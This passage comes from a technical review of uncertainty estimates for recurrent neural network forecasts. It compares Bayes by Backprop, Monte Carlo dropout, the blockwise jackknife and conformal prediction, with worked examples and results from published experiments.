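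They also advise against learning the prior's widths by gradient descent. The prior has only a few parameters, so it adapts faster than the weights. It soon fits the poor random weights from the start of training and then penalizes changes to them. Graves's results are mixed. Networks with a single value per weight did badly with a learned prior, with error rates of 35.1% and 49.0%, apparently because the priors became too narrow. But the best network, with an error rate of 23.8%, also had a learned prior.

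### Posterior sharpening

With millions of weights all drawn at random, the gradients in Bayes by Backprop vary a lot from step to step. Fortunato and colleagues reduce this with a second stage that they call posterior sharpening. The program first draws weights φ from the usual distribution with parameters μ and σ. It computes the gradient of the prediction loss on the current minibatch at φ, and then draws the weights that it will actually use from

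N(φ − η·gradient, σ₀²)

where η is a learned step size for each weight. In other words, the draw takes one step downhill on the current data before the network uses it.

The loss penalizes this step through an extra KL term. The prior for the second stage is N(φ, σ₀²), so this term equals the squared length of the step divided by 2σ₀². With σ₀ = 0.02, the value they used, moving one weight by 0.02 adds 0.5 to the loss. The step lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than the penalty.

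After one pass through the Penn Treebank text, perplexity was 227 with sharpening and 258 without, so sharpening clearly sped up early learning. It reduced final perplexity much less, from 75.5 to 74.8.

Sharpening has a drawback for forecasting because the gradient depends on the correct outputs as well as the inputs. With existing text, the program can use the correct next words and add the penalty to the score, which gives an upper bound on the perplexity. A forecaster doesn't yet know tomorrow's electricity demand, so they must use the first-stage distribution. Sharpening can then help only through its effect on the values of μ and σ learned in training.

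### Word prediction and image captions

For the main experiment, Fortunato and colleagues took a published LSTM with two layers of 650 units, removed its dropout and trained it with Bayes by Backprop on the Penn Treebank. Dynamic evaluation, shown in the last column, means that the network keeps learning from the test text as it processes it.

| Network | Test perplexity | With dynamic evaluation |
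|---|---|---|
| LSTM without dropout | 114.5 | – |
| LSTM with ordinary dropout | 82.1 | 77.1 |
| Variational LSTM (Gal and Ghahramani's dropout) | 79.0 | – |
| Bayes by Backprop | 75.5 | 70.7 |
| Bayes by Backprop with sharpening | at most 74.8 | at most 69.8 |

The fall in perplexity from 82.1 to 75.5 means the network gave the correct word about 9% more probability, as a geometric mean over the test text. Bayes by Backprop also beat Gan and colleagues' sampler on an LSTM of the same size.

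This is good evidence of regularisation, though the comparison probably favours the new method somewhat. Fortunato and colleagues searched 27 combinations of prior settings and tuned the learning rate, but took the scores for the other networks from earlier publications. They did not aim for the best possible score, and other architectures had already reached 70.9.

The captioning experiment started from Show and Tell, a model that won a captioning competition in 2015. Its convolutional network turns a picture into the initial state of an LSTM, which generates the caption. Fortunato and colleagues changed only how the LSTM was trained. Perplexity improved slightly, from 8.3 to 8.1. Two scores that compare the captions with human-written ones improved more, with BLEU-4 rising from 28.8 to 30.2 and CIDEr from 89.8 to 96.0.

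None of the Penn Treebank scores for Bayes by Backprop in the table comes from averaging over the posterior. Fortunato et al. scored the plain version by setting every weight to its mean and running the network once. They report that averaging over draws was not significantly better, and that both Graves and Blundell et al. had found the same. The score of 75.5 therefore shows that noise on the weights during training leads to good means, but it gives no evidence about the standard deviations. A network with its weights fixed at their means also has no credible interval.

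An approximate posterior can have an accurate mean but an inaccurate spread. *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) proves this for a class of parametric models with hidden variables. With enough data, the mean-field point estimates are about as accurate as maximum likelihood, even though the method understates their uncertainty. The proof does not cover neural networks, but it shows why low perplexity is not enough evidence that a model's credible intervals are reliable.

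### The reversed-text test

Fortunato and colleagues tested uncertainty directly with their own benchmark, which reverses the order of the roughly 80,000 words in the Penn Treebank test set. Backwards English is unlike the training data, so a network should be less certain about the next word. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when a few words get most of the probability. They reported how much the entropy per word rose on the reversed text, in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

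| Network | Rise in entropy (nats per word) |
|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, average of 10 draws | about 0.67 |
| Bayes by Backprop, weights at their means | just under 0.65 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | under 0.58 |
| The same network with dropout switched off | under 0.62 |

Bayes by Backprop did better than dropout, but it keeps most of its advantage when the weights are fixed at their means. Using the distribution over the weights improves the result by only about 0.02 nats. For dropout, sampling made the result worse. The test therefore mainly compares two ways of training a single network.

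A large rise in entropy doesn't show good calibration either, because a network that is too certain about ordinary text can also produce one. The published figures suggest that this happened. In a calibrated model, the average entropy equals the average loss. With weights at their means, the network's entropy on the reversed text was 4.48 nats per word, which puts its entropy on ordinary text at about 3.83. But a perplexity of 75.5 corresponds to an average loss of 4.32 nats. If the same trained network produced both the entropy and the perplexity, it was overconfident on ordinary text by about half a nat per word.

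The network was also rather confident on reversed text. Its predictions had an entropy of 4.48 nats, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 88 words. A model that ignored context and used only word frequencies would have an entropy of 6.33 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 560.

Neither experiment includes a numerical forecast, so Fortunato and colleagues could not measure the coverage of any intervals. They base their claim of good uncertainty estimates on the reversed text.

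### Independent weights and the width of the intervals

The main objection to Bayes by Backprop is that the weights are independent of one another in its approximate posterior, q, while in the true posterior a change in one weight can often make up for a change in another. Fortunato and colleagues acknowledge that variational methods typically underestimate uncertainty, though they note that there are counterexamples.

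For example, suppose the true posterior of two weights is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight and a correlation of 0.9. The best independent approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.44, because it matches the weight's standard deviation when the other weight is held fixed. If the forecast depends on the sum of the weights, the sum's true standard deviation is 1.95, but the approximation gives 0.62, so an interval labelled 95% holds about 46% of the posterior probability. If the forecast depends on their difference, the true standard deviation is 0.45 and the approximation again gives 0.62, so the interval is 38% too wide. In this example, the approximation understates the uncertainty about each weight, but it can understate or overstate the uncertainty of a forecast, depending on how the forecast combines the weights.

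In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved that the error can be severe in small networks. They considered non-recurrent networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. With a single input and independent normal weights, the output's variance anywhere between −1 and 1 cannot exceed the sum of its variances at −1 and 1. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both ends, it can be at most about 0.14 in the middle, however far the middle is from any data. This limit holds for every choice of means and standard deviations, so a better optimiser or prior cannot remove it.

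The proof relies on the output weights being independent. The hidden units' contributions to the variance then add up, with no negative covariances to make the variance small at both ends and large between them. In an experiment with two clusters of data, HMC showed much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them, while the variational network was equally confident in both places. A demand forecaster trained on cold and hot weeks, but no mild ones, could be similarly overconfident about mild weeks. An earlier workshop paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), found that mean-field inference did well on the usual random test sets of standard regression benchmarks but could fail catastrophically when the test points came from a gap in the data.

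Adding layers may help, since Foong and colleagues also proved that networks with two hidden layers and independent weights can approximate any continuous mean and variance function as closely as desired. But similar failures could still appear when they trained deeper networks on the variational loss, so training may not find a good approximation even when one exists.

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, are more optimistic. They start with a network with no nonlinearity, whose layers multiply into a single matrix. With three or more layers, the entries of that matrix can all be correlated even if all the weights in the layers are independent. A deep network with independent weights can therefore behave like a shallower one with correlated weights. They extend part of this result to networks with piecewise-linear units. Using HMC on small models, they find that assuming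 independence loses less information as depth increases. In larger convolutional networks, they find no significant difference between one method with independent weights and a version of it with correlated weights.

An unrolled RNN is very deep, so this result looks encouraging, but the proof doesn't directly apply to RNNs because it assumes that each layer has independent weights. An RNN multiplies by the same matrix at every step.

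The newest result is a stronger challenge to the usual objection. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) studied Bayesian linear regression, where they could compare the approximation with the exact posterior. They proved that, under a normal prior with the same variance for every weight, the mean-field variance of the prediction is on average at least as large as the exact one for inputs distributed like the training data. This happens because the data constrain the combinations of weights that matter for familiar inputs, such as the difference in the two-weight example, and the approximation is too wide in those directions. It is too narrow in the directions that the data constrain little, which matter for unfamiliar inputs.

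The excess can be extreme when there are many weights and the data vary in only a few directions. With 1,024 weights and inputs along a single line, the mean-field prediction was almost as uncertain as the prior. Odgers and colleagues then trained two small neural networks on a sine curve. The one with 512 units per layer had much wider credible intervals than the one with 16, even around the training data. They call this result preliminary and did not compare either network with an exact posterior. Their theorem also excludes the two-width prior that Fortunato and colleagues used, whose narrow component leaves unneeded weights with hardly any variance to add to the prediction.

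Izmailov and colleagues found that mean-field inference was more confident than HMC in their image classifier, as the usual objection implies. But it was also among the best-calibrated methods, because HMC was underconfident on that task. Intervals narrower than the true posterior's do not always have worse coverage, since the posterior can be too wide for the data.

These results indicate that independent normal distributions understate uncertainty about the weights and can badly understate uncertainty about forecasts in data gaps or new conditions. On familiar inputs, their intervals may instead be too wide. A forecaster would probably prefer the reverse, because intervals matter most when conditions change. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) describes the independence assumption as too restrictive for a reliable posterior and reports that richer approximations are usually better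 calibrated. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an approximation that builds each weight matrix from two thin random matrices, so that weights sharing a row or column of these factors are correlated. This approach needs far fewer parameters than a mean and a variance for every weight.

None of these studies measured forecast intervals from a recurrent network, and independent evidence on variational LSTMs of any kind is thin. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared uncertainty methods on images, text and advertising data. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits but performed best on strongly rotated or shifted images. Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on LSTMs, which counts against the claim that it is a simple change to training. In their text experiment, on an LSTM with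 32 units, they applied it only to the final layer. That version made more confident mistakes than the ordinary network, especially on text unrelated to the training topics. But this is a weak test of Bayes by Backprop for RNNs, because the recurrent weights had single values rather than distributions, and uncertainty about those weights compounds from step to step.

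## The case for using dropout as an approximate posterior

Bayes by Backprop learns a standard deviation for every weight. Gal and Ghahramani argue that this is unnecessary because dropout, a common defence against overfitting, is itself variational inference with a particular choice of q. A network trained with dropout in the right places therefore already has an approximate posterior. A forecaster can sample from it by leaving dropout on while forecasting and running the network many times, which is called Monte Carlo dropout.

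Researchers disagreed about where to apply dropout in recurrent networks. Several groups had found that dropping hidden units disrupted the network's memory. The standard method, from Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals in 2014, therefore applied dropout only to the inputs and outputs of each layer, with a new random mask at every step, and left the recurrent connections alone. In a simple RNN, if each hidden unit is dropped with probability 0.25 and the mask changes at every step, a given unit has a 0.3% chance of staying on for 20 steps. If one mask is used for the whole sequence, the chance is 75%.

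### Why masking units amounts to drawing weights

Let wₖ be row k of a weight matrix, which holds the weights that carry the value of unit k into the next layer. Gal and Ghahramani's approximate posterior for this row is a mixture of two normal distributions:

q(wₖ) = p N(0, σ²I) + (1 − p) N(mₖ, σ²I)

Here p is the dropout rate, chosen in advance, mₖ is the row of weights that training adjusts, and σ is very small. A draw from q is almost exactly zero with probability p and almost exactly mₖ otherwise. All the weights in a dropped row are close to zero together, so the weights in a row are not independent, unlike in Bayes by Backprop.

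The layer computes x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, so setting the row wₖ to zero has the same effect as setting xₖ to zero. Drawing every row from q is therefore the same calculation as dropping units at random. The first part of the variational loss, estimated with one draw, is then the usual dropout loss.

That leaves the KL term. For a row of d weights and a normal prior with standard deviation s, it is approximately

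(1 − p)|mₖ|²/2s² − H(p) + d log(s/σ) + constant

where H(p) is the entropy of the random choice between dropping the row and keeping it. Training changes only mₖ, so only the first part matters, and that part is weight decay. A program that trains a network with dropout and weight decay is already minimising the variational loss.

The small σ is needed because with σ = 0, q would put all its probability on two points, to which a normal prior gives zero probability, and the KL divergence would be undefined. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) examined two proposed repairs: adding a little noise to the weights and restricting them to a fine grid. In the limit, both lead to the same objective once a constant is subtracted, and its gradients match those that Gal and Ghahramani use. But this objective is no longer a lower bound on log p(D), so it is unreliable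 for choosing the prior's width. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why practitioners have to tune such settings on validation data.

The model now determines where the masks go. An RNN has one input matrix W and one recurrent matrix U, so a sequence gets one draw of each, and the same units stay off at every step. U has a distribution like any other matrix, so the recurrent connections need a mask too. In a language model, the table that turns words into vectors is also a weight matrix, and dropping one of its rows removes that word everywhere in the sequence.

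### The masked LSTM

In an LSTM, let zₓ and zₕ be the masks for the input and the previous hidden state. They are vectors of zeros and ones that the program draws once per sequence. With ∘ for multiplication element by element, and leaving out the offsets, the update is

i = sigm((xₜ ∘ zₓ)Wᵢ + (hₜ₋₁ ∘ zₕ)Uᵢ)

f = sigm((xₜ ∘ zₓ)W_f + (hₜ₋₁ ∘ zₕ)U_f)

o = sigm((xₜ ∘ zₓ)Wₒ + (hₜ₋₁ ∘ zₕ)Uₒ)

g = tanh((xₜ ∘ zₓ)W_g + (hₜ₋₁ ∘ zₕ)U_g)

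cₜ = f ∘ cₜ₋₁ + i ∘ g

hₜ = o ∘ tanh(cₜ)

Here i, f and o are the input, forget and output gates, g is the proposed new content, and sigm maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The memory cell c has no mask of its own.

Gal and Ghahramani call this version "tied" because all four layers share the same two masks. It corresponds to stacking the eight matrices into one large matrix and dropping whole rows of it. In the "untied" version, each of the eight matrices has its own mask, so a hidden unit can be dropped from the forget gate but kept in the output gate. The two versions are the same network without dropout, but they have different approximate posteriors when dropout is applied.

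For their main test, Gal and Ghahramani changed the dropout in the Penn Treebank LSTMs of Zaremba and colleagues. They ran 1,000 passes with different masks for the averaged results, and turned dropout off and used the mean weights for the single-pass results.

| Network | Medium (650 units per layer): test perplexity | Large (1,500): test perplexity | Training speed, medium / large (words per second) |
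|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout, early stopping | 121.7 | 127.4 | 5,500 / 2,500 |
| Zaremba and colleagues' dropout | 82.7 | 78.4 | 5,500 / 2,500 |
| Fixed masks, tied, single pass | 79.7 | 75.0 | 4,700 / 2,400 |
| Fixed masks, tied, averaged | 79.0 | 74.1 | same training |
| Fixed masks, untied, single pass | 79.7 | 75.2 | 2,700 / 1,600 |
| Fixed masks, untied, averaged | 78.6 | 73.4 | same training |

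Untying the masks helps only when predictions are averaged over several forward passes, and it slows training considerably. Gal and Ghahramani attribute the slowdown to their code, which ran four small matrix products instead of one large one.

The comparison with the older dropout doesn't fully isolate the effect of the dropout method, because Gal and Ghahramani also tuned weight decay, which Zaremba and colleagues had set to zero, and searched for new dropout rates. In a second test, on 5,000 film reviews, the LSTM with fixed masks was the only LSTM that did not overfit as training went on. But the lowest test error came from an unregularised recurrent network of another type, stopped after its second pass through the data. Neither test examined the spread of the predictions, and Gal and Ghahramani left model uncertainty in these LSTMs to future research.

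### Fresh masks at every step

*Pushing the Bounds of Dropout* (Melis, Blundell and colleagues, 2018) showed that using a fresh mask at every time step is also variational inference, but for a different model, contrary to Gal and Ghahramani's claim that the Bayesian view requires a fixed mask. In this model, each time step has its own set of weights, w¹, …, wᵀ, and both the prior and the approximate posterior q are products over the steps, so a draw from q gives a fresh mask at each step. The KL term becomes a sum of T identical terms, each equal to the old one, so it is still weight decay.

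That model is odd for most forecasting problems. Its prior treats the weights at different time steps as independent, so the exact posterior would have to be inferred separately for each step's weights, and for any step beyond the training length it would equal the prior. The weights are shared across steps only through q, which uses the same m at every step, whereas fixed masks make the sharing part of the model itself.

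On accuracy the choice makes little difference, at least for LSTMs. Gal and Ghahramani's experiments had suggested an advantage of about 15 points of perplexity for fixed masks. Melis and colleagues tuned both versions extensively on the Penn Treebank and found about one point:

| LSTM | Fixed masks: test perplexity | Fresh masks: test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 10 million weights | 57.5 | 58.6 |
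| 4 layers, 24 million weights | 56.0 | 56.9 |

They make no claim about simple RNNs. An LSTM probably tolerates fresh masks better because its memory cell carries information forward unmasked.

Two dropout schemes with similar perplexity can still give different intervals. Drawing a new mask at every step changes the weights each time, so errors partly cancel, as in the one-weight example, and the forecasts usually spread less than with a fixed mask. A forecaster who believes that one constant set of weights generated the whole sequence needs the fixed mask, even if it barely improves perplexity.

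Melis and colleagues also question whether averaging over masks has much to do with a posterior. They prove that the dropout loss bounds the objectives of a family of models, including the network with dropout switched off, and that this network generally fits the training data best. On the Penn Treebank, its training loss was 2.73, against 2.88 for a geometric average over masks. Ordinary averaging lowered perplexity on test text from 58.6 to 56.5, but a single pass reached 56.0 once they adjusted one number, the softmax temperature, to make all the predicted probabilities more even. Averaging had mostly given rare words a little more probability. The gains from averaging in Gal and Ghahramani's table may have the same cause, so they are weak evidence for the approximate posterior.

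### An interval that need not narrow

A posterior should tighten as data accumulate, but under dropout the random part of the approximate posterior q depends on the dropout rate p, which does not depend on the data. Melis and colleagues credit this objection to a 2016 workshop paper by Ian Osband. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer later stated it as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The lemma says that duplicating the whole dataset any number of times does not change the distribution of predictions from dropout training, because the training loss is an average over the examples and duplication leaves that average unchanged.

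A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a network has 100 units that always output 1, and its forecast is the sum of their 100 output weights. It must learn a constant from n measurements that average 1, each with noise of standard deviation 1. The prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, so the forecast has a prior standard deviation of 1 and an exact posterior standard deviation of 1/√(n + 1). The table compares this posterior standard deviation with the forecast's spread under dropout, including the weight decay that the prior implies.

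| Measurements | Exact posterior | Dropout, rate fixed at 0.2 | Dropout, learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.047 | 0.091 |
| 399 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.094 |
| 39,999 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.030 |

With a fixed dropout rate, the credible interval is about four times too narrow at first, correct at 399 measurements, and ten times too wide at 39,999. This is because an average of 80 units survive, give or take 4, so the forecast varies by about 5% regardless of the data. With 10,000 units it would vary by 0.5%. The user in effect sets the interval's width by choosing the dropout rate and the size of the layer.

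Osband's lemma assumes that the weight-decay penalty per example stays the same as the dataset grows. In the variational derivation, the penalty counts once for the whole dataset, so the penalty per example shrinks as data are added. In this case, the weaker penalty makes the interval slightly wider, because the weights grow a little and dropping units then changes the output slightly more.

The width also scales with the forecast. If the measurements averaged 10 instead of 1, the dropout standard deviation would be about 0.5, but the exact posterior's would not change. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) found both effects in larger, nonlinear networks. The estimate of model uncertainty did not depend on the amount of training data, and it grew with the size of the output, most visibly when dropout was applied just before the last linear layer.

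The spread can still shrink, because the training loss penalises disagreement between masks, and a flexible network can learn to make its masked versions agree wherever it has data. The versions can also agree too closely. In a regression example in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), dropout gave almost no uncertainty in regions with data, and the individual draws were too spiky to look like sensible posterior samples.

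These criticisms all concern Bernoulli dropout, which switches units on or off and is the kind Gal and Ghahramani use. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) criticises Gaussian dropout, for a reason unrelated to narrowing. Gaussian dropout multiplies each weight by a random number centred on 1, and its Bayesian version uses a log-uniform prior, with density proportional to 1/|w|. This density has infinite mass near zero. If the likelihood is continuous and positive there, as it is for standard networks, the posterior also has infinite mass and cannot be normalised. The resulting spread therefore doesn't approximate any posterior. This objection does not apply to Bernoulli dropout with a normal prior.

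### Learning the dropout rate

The simplest reply is that the user should tune the dropout rate. In the small case, a rate of about 0.8 would give roughly the right interval for 24 measurements, and a rate of 0.0025 would do so for 39,999. But practitioners usually tune the rate for accuracy. Gal and Ghahramani chose rates between 0.2 and 0.5 to minimise validation perplexity, and a rate that regularises well does not necessarily give intervals of the right width.

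In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) learn the dropout rate p during training instead of fixing it beforehand. Mask values are either 0 or 1, which leaves no usable gradient for p, so they replace the mask with a smooth approximation that can take values in between. The H(p) part of the KL term was constant when p was fixed, but now it affects training. It pushes the rate towards one half, while the prediction loss pushes it lower and has more influence as the amount of data grows. They report better-calibrated uncertainty, and in reinforcement learning the uncertainty can adapt as an agent observes more.

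This answers the objection in principle, but Osband and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees how fast the approximation improves or how close it comes to exact inference. The last column of the table gives the result of minimising the full variational loss over both the rate and the weights. The rate stays near one half for the first few hundred measurements, because H(p) counts once for each of the 100 units and outweighs the data. By 39,999 measurements the rate has fallen to about 0.08, and the interval has narrowed but is still six times too wide. The rate would fall sooner in a layer that feeds many outputs, because dropping a unit there worsens the fit more.

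A later method, *Rate-In* (2024), adjusts the rates at prediction time until dropout destroys a set amount of information. On synthetic data its intervals were narrower and more stable than those from a constant rate of 0.10. The user still has to choose how much information to lose.

### Building response and service scaling

Monte Carlo dropout remains popular in applied work, usually with a fixed rate. In *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs*, Sapkota, Li and Li (2026) use it with an LSTM of 200 hidden units that replaces slow simulations of buildings in earthquakes and high winds. The LSTM predicts how the structure moves from the ground motion or wind load and from uncertain properties of the structure, such as damping, whose values are repeated at every time step. They run the trained network 100 times with a dropout rate of 20% and draw a 95% band from the predictions.

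| Structure | Training / test simulations | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Single oscillator, earthquake | 150 / 40 | 671 minutes |
| Six-storey building, earthquake | 750 / 200 | 191 minutes |
| 37-storey steel frame, wind | 750 / 200 | 70 minutes |

The predicted movements and peak displacements closely matched the full simulations. In the steel frame, the bands were much wider for strain in a column than for the displacement of whole floors. Sapkota and colleagues find this plausible because the program computes strain from the displacements, and small errors in the displacements have a large effect on the strain.

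The bands are hard to interpret. Sapkota and colleagues say the bands reflect the limited data and training effort, but they used the same 20% dropout rate throughout and did not retrain any network on more or less data to see whether the band changed. They apply dropout only to the final, fully connected layer, so the recurrent weights, whose errors compound from step to step, have single values. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* found that dropout in this position gives a spread that follows the size of the output. Sapkota and colleagues also set the noise variance to zero, to match the LSTM's deterministic mapping from inputs to outputs, and this removes the weight decay. With zero noise, Bayes' rule would exclude every network that fails to reproduce the training responses exactly, almost certainly including those missing a fifth of their final connections. They do not report how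 often the bands contain the simulated response.

*SLO-Scaler* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of predictions to decide how many copies of each part of a web application to run. It tries to keep the 95th-percentile response time below 200 milliseconds without paying for idle machines. A two-layer LSTM takes the last 20 measurements of request rate, response time, processor load and memory use, and forecasts five steps ahead. The program runs the LSTM 30 times with a dropout rate of 0.1 and counts the runs that predict a response time over the limit. It then uses a Beta distribution to compute a 90% credible interval for the probability of a violation from this count.

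If the whole interval lies above 0.6, the program scales up the service it has identified as the bottleneck. If the whole interval lies below 0.2 three times in a row, it removes one copy. In between, it adds one copy to the bottleneck as a precaution. With 30 runs, these rules reduce to fixed counts. A full increase requires at least 23 runs over the limit, a reduction requires at most 2, and 3 to 22 lead to one extra copy. The Beta interval measures only the error from using 30 runs instead of infinitely many, so more runs would shrink it even if the LSTM's forecasts were no better. The dropout rate influences scaling more directly, because a wider spread in the predicted request rate increases the number of copies in a full scale-up.

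In tests with a sudden burst of traffic, the system did well:

| System | Violations | Average copies | Scaling events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard processor-load rule | 15.3% | 4.8 | 87 |
| LSTM with single forecasts | 9.4% | 3.9 | 58 |
| SLO-Scaler without uncertainty | 8.5% | 3.5 | 61 |
| SLO-Scaler | 6.7% | 3.2 | 36 |

Without the uncertainty estimate, the program reacted to every forecast above the limit, so it kept adding and removing copies. This is decent evidence that a rough measure of disagreement can make an automatic controller steadier, though Wang and colleagues do not compare it with a simpler safeguard, such as waiting for two high forecasts in a row. They also don't test whether violations happen 60% of the time when the predicted chance is 60%. They acknowledge that Monte Carlo dropout mainly captures model uncertainty and may understate total uncertainty when traffic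 patterns change.

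## The case for adding intervals to an ordinary trained network

Intervals from dropout have no theoretical guarantee of containing the outcome as often as they should, and Alaa and van der Schaar see this as a fault of Bayesian RNNs in general. A credible interval's coverage in repeated use can depend heavily on how the user tunes the settings. Alaa and van der Schaar also object that Bayesian RNNs take too much computation. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues add that the user must find a good prior, and that a distribution over the weights at least doubles the number of parameters.

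Both groups therefore train an RNN in the usual way and build predictive intervals afterwards. They choose a miss rate α, such as 0.1 for a 90% interval, and want a proven upper limit on how often the intervals miss the true value.

### The blockwise jackknife

The jackknife is an old statistical method that deletes one observation, refits the model, records the change, and repeats this for every observation. In a time series, neighbouring observations carry much of the same information, so deleting one changes little. Alaa and van der Schaar delete whole blocks instead. If the training data form a table with one row per sequence and one column per time step, a block is either a full row or a run of K columns. Deleting rows suits data with many short sequences, such as hospital records, and deleting columns suits data with a few long ones, such as share prices.

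With rows as blocks, the procedure is as follows:

1. The program trains the RNN once on all n sequences.
2. For each training sequence i, it estimates w₋ᵢ, the weights that training without that sequence would have produced.
3. It runs the network with w₋ᵢ on the deleted sequence and records the absolute error rᵢ at each time step.
4. For a new sequence, it runs the network with every w₋ᵢ, which gives n forecasts fᵢ.
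5. It takes the 1 − α quantile of the values fᵢ + rᵢ as the upper end of the interval, and the α quantile of the values fᵢ − rᵢ as the lower end.

At a given time step, the errors rᵢ are the same for every new sequence, but the forecasts fᵢ differ more from one another when the sequence is unlike most of the training data. The interval can therefore widen for an unusual patient, although it does not show how much of its width comes from noise and how much from model uncertainty.

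Alaa and van der Schaar tried this on the records of 5,833 intensive-care patients, forecasting each patient's white blood cell count for the next day. In their example, antibiotics can push a high count down too far, so a doctor gives them only if the lower end of the interval is at least 4 billion cells per litre, the level below which the count is dangerously low.

Step 2 would require 5,833 rounds of training, so they replace it with an influence function, a formula that estimates the effect of deleting data. The trained weights ŵ minimise the loss, so the gradient there is zero. Deleting a block whose own loss has gradient gᵢ leaves a gradient of −gᵢ, and one step towards the new minimum gives

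w₋ᵢ ≈ ŵ + H⁻¹gᵢ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Inverting H directly takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of weights. The program therefore approximates H⁻¹gᵢ by the series gᵢ + (I − H)gᵢ + (I − H)²gᵢ + …, estimating H from randomly chosen sequences. To make the series converge, it rescales the loss and adds a small constant to the curvature.

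### What the jackknife guarantees

Alaa and van der Schaar's theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α at each time step with exact retraining. Their experiments use α = 0.1, for which the guaranteed coverage is only 80%. The theorem also requires the block length K to match the "mixing time", the number of steps after which the past has no influence on the future. Many standard models have no such time. For example, if a state keeps 90% of its value at each step and receives fresh noise, its dependence on the past fades but never reaches zero.

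This problem does not arise when each row is a whole sequence independent of the others. The proof is less convincing for a single long series. It cuts the series into segments as long as the mixing time and treats them as independent, but neighbouring segments can still be dependent because the last step of one comes right before the first step of the next. Alaa and van der Schaar deleted whole sequences in all their experiments, so they did not test the method on column blocks.

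The influence function has no guarantee even for whole sequences, because the theorem covers only exact retraining. In a model with one weight, fitted to the average of some measurements, leaving out a block with a share s of the data changes the weight, and the formula gives only 1 − s times the true change. The error is negligible for one patient in 5,833, but for a block with a fifth of the data, the estimated change is 20% too small. A real network adds other errors, because its loss is not quadratic and training often stops before the minimum, so the gradient is not exactly zero. The constant added to the curvature also shrinks the estimated changes, most of all in directions where the loss is nearly flat, which are the directions that the data constrain least.

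A year later, Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar compared this jackknife with a new method. They reported that the jackknife took "prohibitively long", ran it once on each synthetic dataset, compared with five times for the other methods, and left it out of the tests on real data. When the noise variance rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the average width of the jackknife's intervals fell from 98 to 33, while the new method's stayed at about 17. This is weak evidence, with only one run per setting, but it suggests that the approximation can be unstable.

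### Conformal forecasting

The new method applies conformal prediction to RNNs and needs neither retraining nor second derivatives. To forecast H steps ahead:

1. The forecaster sets aside m sequences as a calibration set and trains the RNN on the rest.
2. The program runs the trained RNN on every calibration sequence and records the absolute error at each of the H steps.
3. For each step h, it sorts the m errors and takes the one in position (m + 1)(1 − α/H), counting from the smallest and rounding up. This error is εₕ.
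4. For a new sequence, the interval at step h is the forecast plus or minus εₕ.

Suppose an RNN forecasts a town's electricity demand for the next two days, and the forecaster has calibration data from 19 similar towns. The forecaster wants both days' demand to fall inside the intervals with a probability of at least 80%, so α = 0.2, H = 2 and α/H = 0.1. Since 20 × 0.9 = 18, ε for each day is the 18th smallest of the 19 errors, which is the second largest. If the three largest errors were 30, 34 and 41 megawatts for day one and 45, 52 and 70 for day two, then ε₁ is 34 and ε₂ is 52. If the forecasts are 500 and 520 megawatts, the intervals are 466 to 534 and 468 to 572.

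The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. The new town's error on day one and the 19 calibration errors make 20 in total. If the new town is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 18 smallest. Each day's interval therefore misses 10% of the time, and the chance of at least one miss over the two days is at most 20%. Without the division by H, each interval would have 80% coverage, and both would contain the true values only 64% of the time if the misses were independent.

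This argument does not require a good forecast, a correct model or a particular distribution of errors. An RNN that forecasts poorly gets wide intervals. The program can also compute intervals for any other α from the same list of errors.

However, the calibration sequences are no longer available for training. On the hospital data, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues trained the conformal RNN on 2,000 sequences and the competing networks on 3,823.

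Dividing α by H also makes the intervals wider than necessary when errors at different steps tend to occur together. If the new town's values in the example always fell outside the intervals on both days or neither, both intervals would hold 90% of the time, although only 80% is required. Over long horizons, the division also requires a lot of calibration data. The position in step 3 must not exceed m, so 90% intervals over 50 steps need at least 499 calibration sequences. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues had 100 for their 50-day forecasts of COVID-19 cases, so the formula selects the 101st smallest of 100 errors, which does not exist. Their published intervals are finite, so the program must have used some other value, and the 90% guarantee does not apply. If it used the largest error at each step, the theorem guarantees only about 50% coverage.

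Pang and Margellos (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, found the same limit with 160 calibration series of COVID-19 cases. The older method gave identical intervals at three different targets. Their own method splits the calibration set in two. It uses the first half to choose a radius for each step, so that the radii contain the required share of whole error paths and their total is as small as possible. It uses the second half to find one number to add to every radius. Each path gets a single score, so they don't have to divide α by 50.

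| Target for the whole 50-day path | Conformal forecasting: total interval length | Pang and Margellos: total interval length |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 165.4 | 106.0 |
| 90% | 165.4 | 133.4 |
| 95% | 165.4 | 186.2 |

At the 95% target, the older intervals are shorter but miss the target slightly. The new method therefore improves on them at 85% and 90%, while at 95% its main benefit is reaching the target.

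### Exchangeability and the single long series

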